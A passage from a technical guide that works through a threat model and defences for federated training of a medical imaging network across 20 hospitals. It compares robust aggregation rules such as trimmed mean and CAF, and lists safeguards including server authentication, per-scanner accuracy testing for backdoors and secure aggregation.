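| How many hospitals are malicious? | At most m = 2, so ε = 10% |
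| How much weight do they have? | 5% each, because all hospitals count equally |
| Who runs the server? | A named organisation that is not one of the hospitals |
| How far do the hospitals trust it? | It is honest and may read individual updates |
| How large is an update? | d = 9.2 million, the whole of a network such as VGG11 |
| How do honest hospitals differ? | In patients, scanners and labelling, with some treating cancers that others rarely see |

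The value m = 2 comes from the illustrative yearly risk of 2%, at which the chance of three or more compromised hospitals is 0.7%. A group that considers collusion plausible should choose a higher value. Even with m = 2, the group should test its defence against three and four malicious hospitals to see how quickly the defence fails.

The server deserves as much attention as the hospitals. If its operator also has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, that risk is almost three times the 0.7% chance that more than two hospitals are compromised. No aggregation rule reduces the risk from the server, so once the rule can handle two malicious hospitals, the consortium would gain more from protecting the server than from raising m to three.

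Under these assumptions, the hospitals could use several of the rules described earlier. The trimmed mean would drop the two highest and two lowest values in each position and average the other 16. Multi-Krum could average up to 13 of the 20 updates. CAF has the strongest guarantee, which limits the bias to 0.92 times the largest spread of the honest updates in any direction. RandEigen's proof doesn't apply, because the malicious fraction of 10% is more than 1/12.

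The small number of hospitals limits CAF's advantage over the trimmed mean. With 18 honest updates, the effective dimension cannot exceed 17, so the improvement is at most a factor of about √17, or 4.1. The error allowed by CAF's guarantee also grows with the spread of the honest updates, which may be large if the hospitals treat very different patients. Letting each hospital keep a private last layer could reduce this spread.

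CAF limits the influence of unusual hospitals without expelling anyone, but it can still give an honest hospital a weight of zero in a round. The server should record these weights, and its operator should contact any hospital that repeatedly gets a low one. Expulsion should require evidence from outside the updates, such as false labels in a sample of scans or signs of a break-in.

Other measures cover what the rule cannot:

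- The server authenticates every hospital before it accepts an update, so an outsider cannot pose as one.
- The group has an outside party review the training software and any changes to it, since a flaw there could affect all 20 hospitals at once.
- The server limits the length of updates before it applies the rule, and keeps earlier versions of the model in case an attack comes to light later.
- The group chooses the final version with a central test set like the one in FeTS. It uses the hospitals' own scores to look for problems but not to pick the winner.
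- Testers report accuracy separately for each hospital, type of cancer and make of scanner. A backdoor linked to a scanner might otherwise be invisible.

The last of these measures will find a backdoor only if the test scans contain its trigger. The group can include scans from every make of scanner it knows about, but not every mark that someone might add to an image. The threat model therefore supports a weaker claim about backdoors than about limiting the loss of accuracy.

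Some hospitals may refuse to let the server read their updates. The group could then have two members run one server each, as described earlier, but the threat model would also have to assume that an attacker does not break into both servers. The group could instead use secure aggregation with proofs that every update is within a length limit τ. Two malicious hospitals could then contribute at most 0.1τ to the average in each round, though nobody could identify them from their updates.
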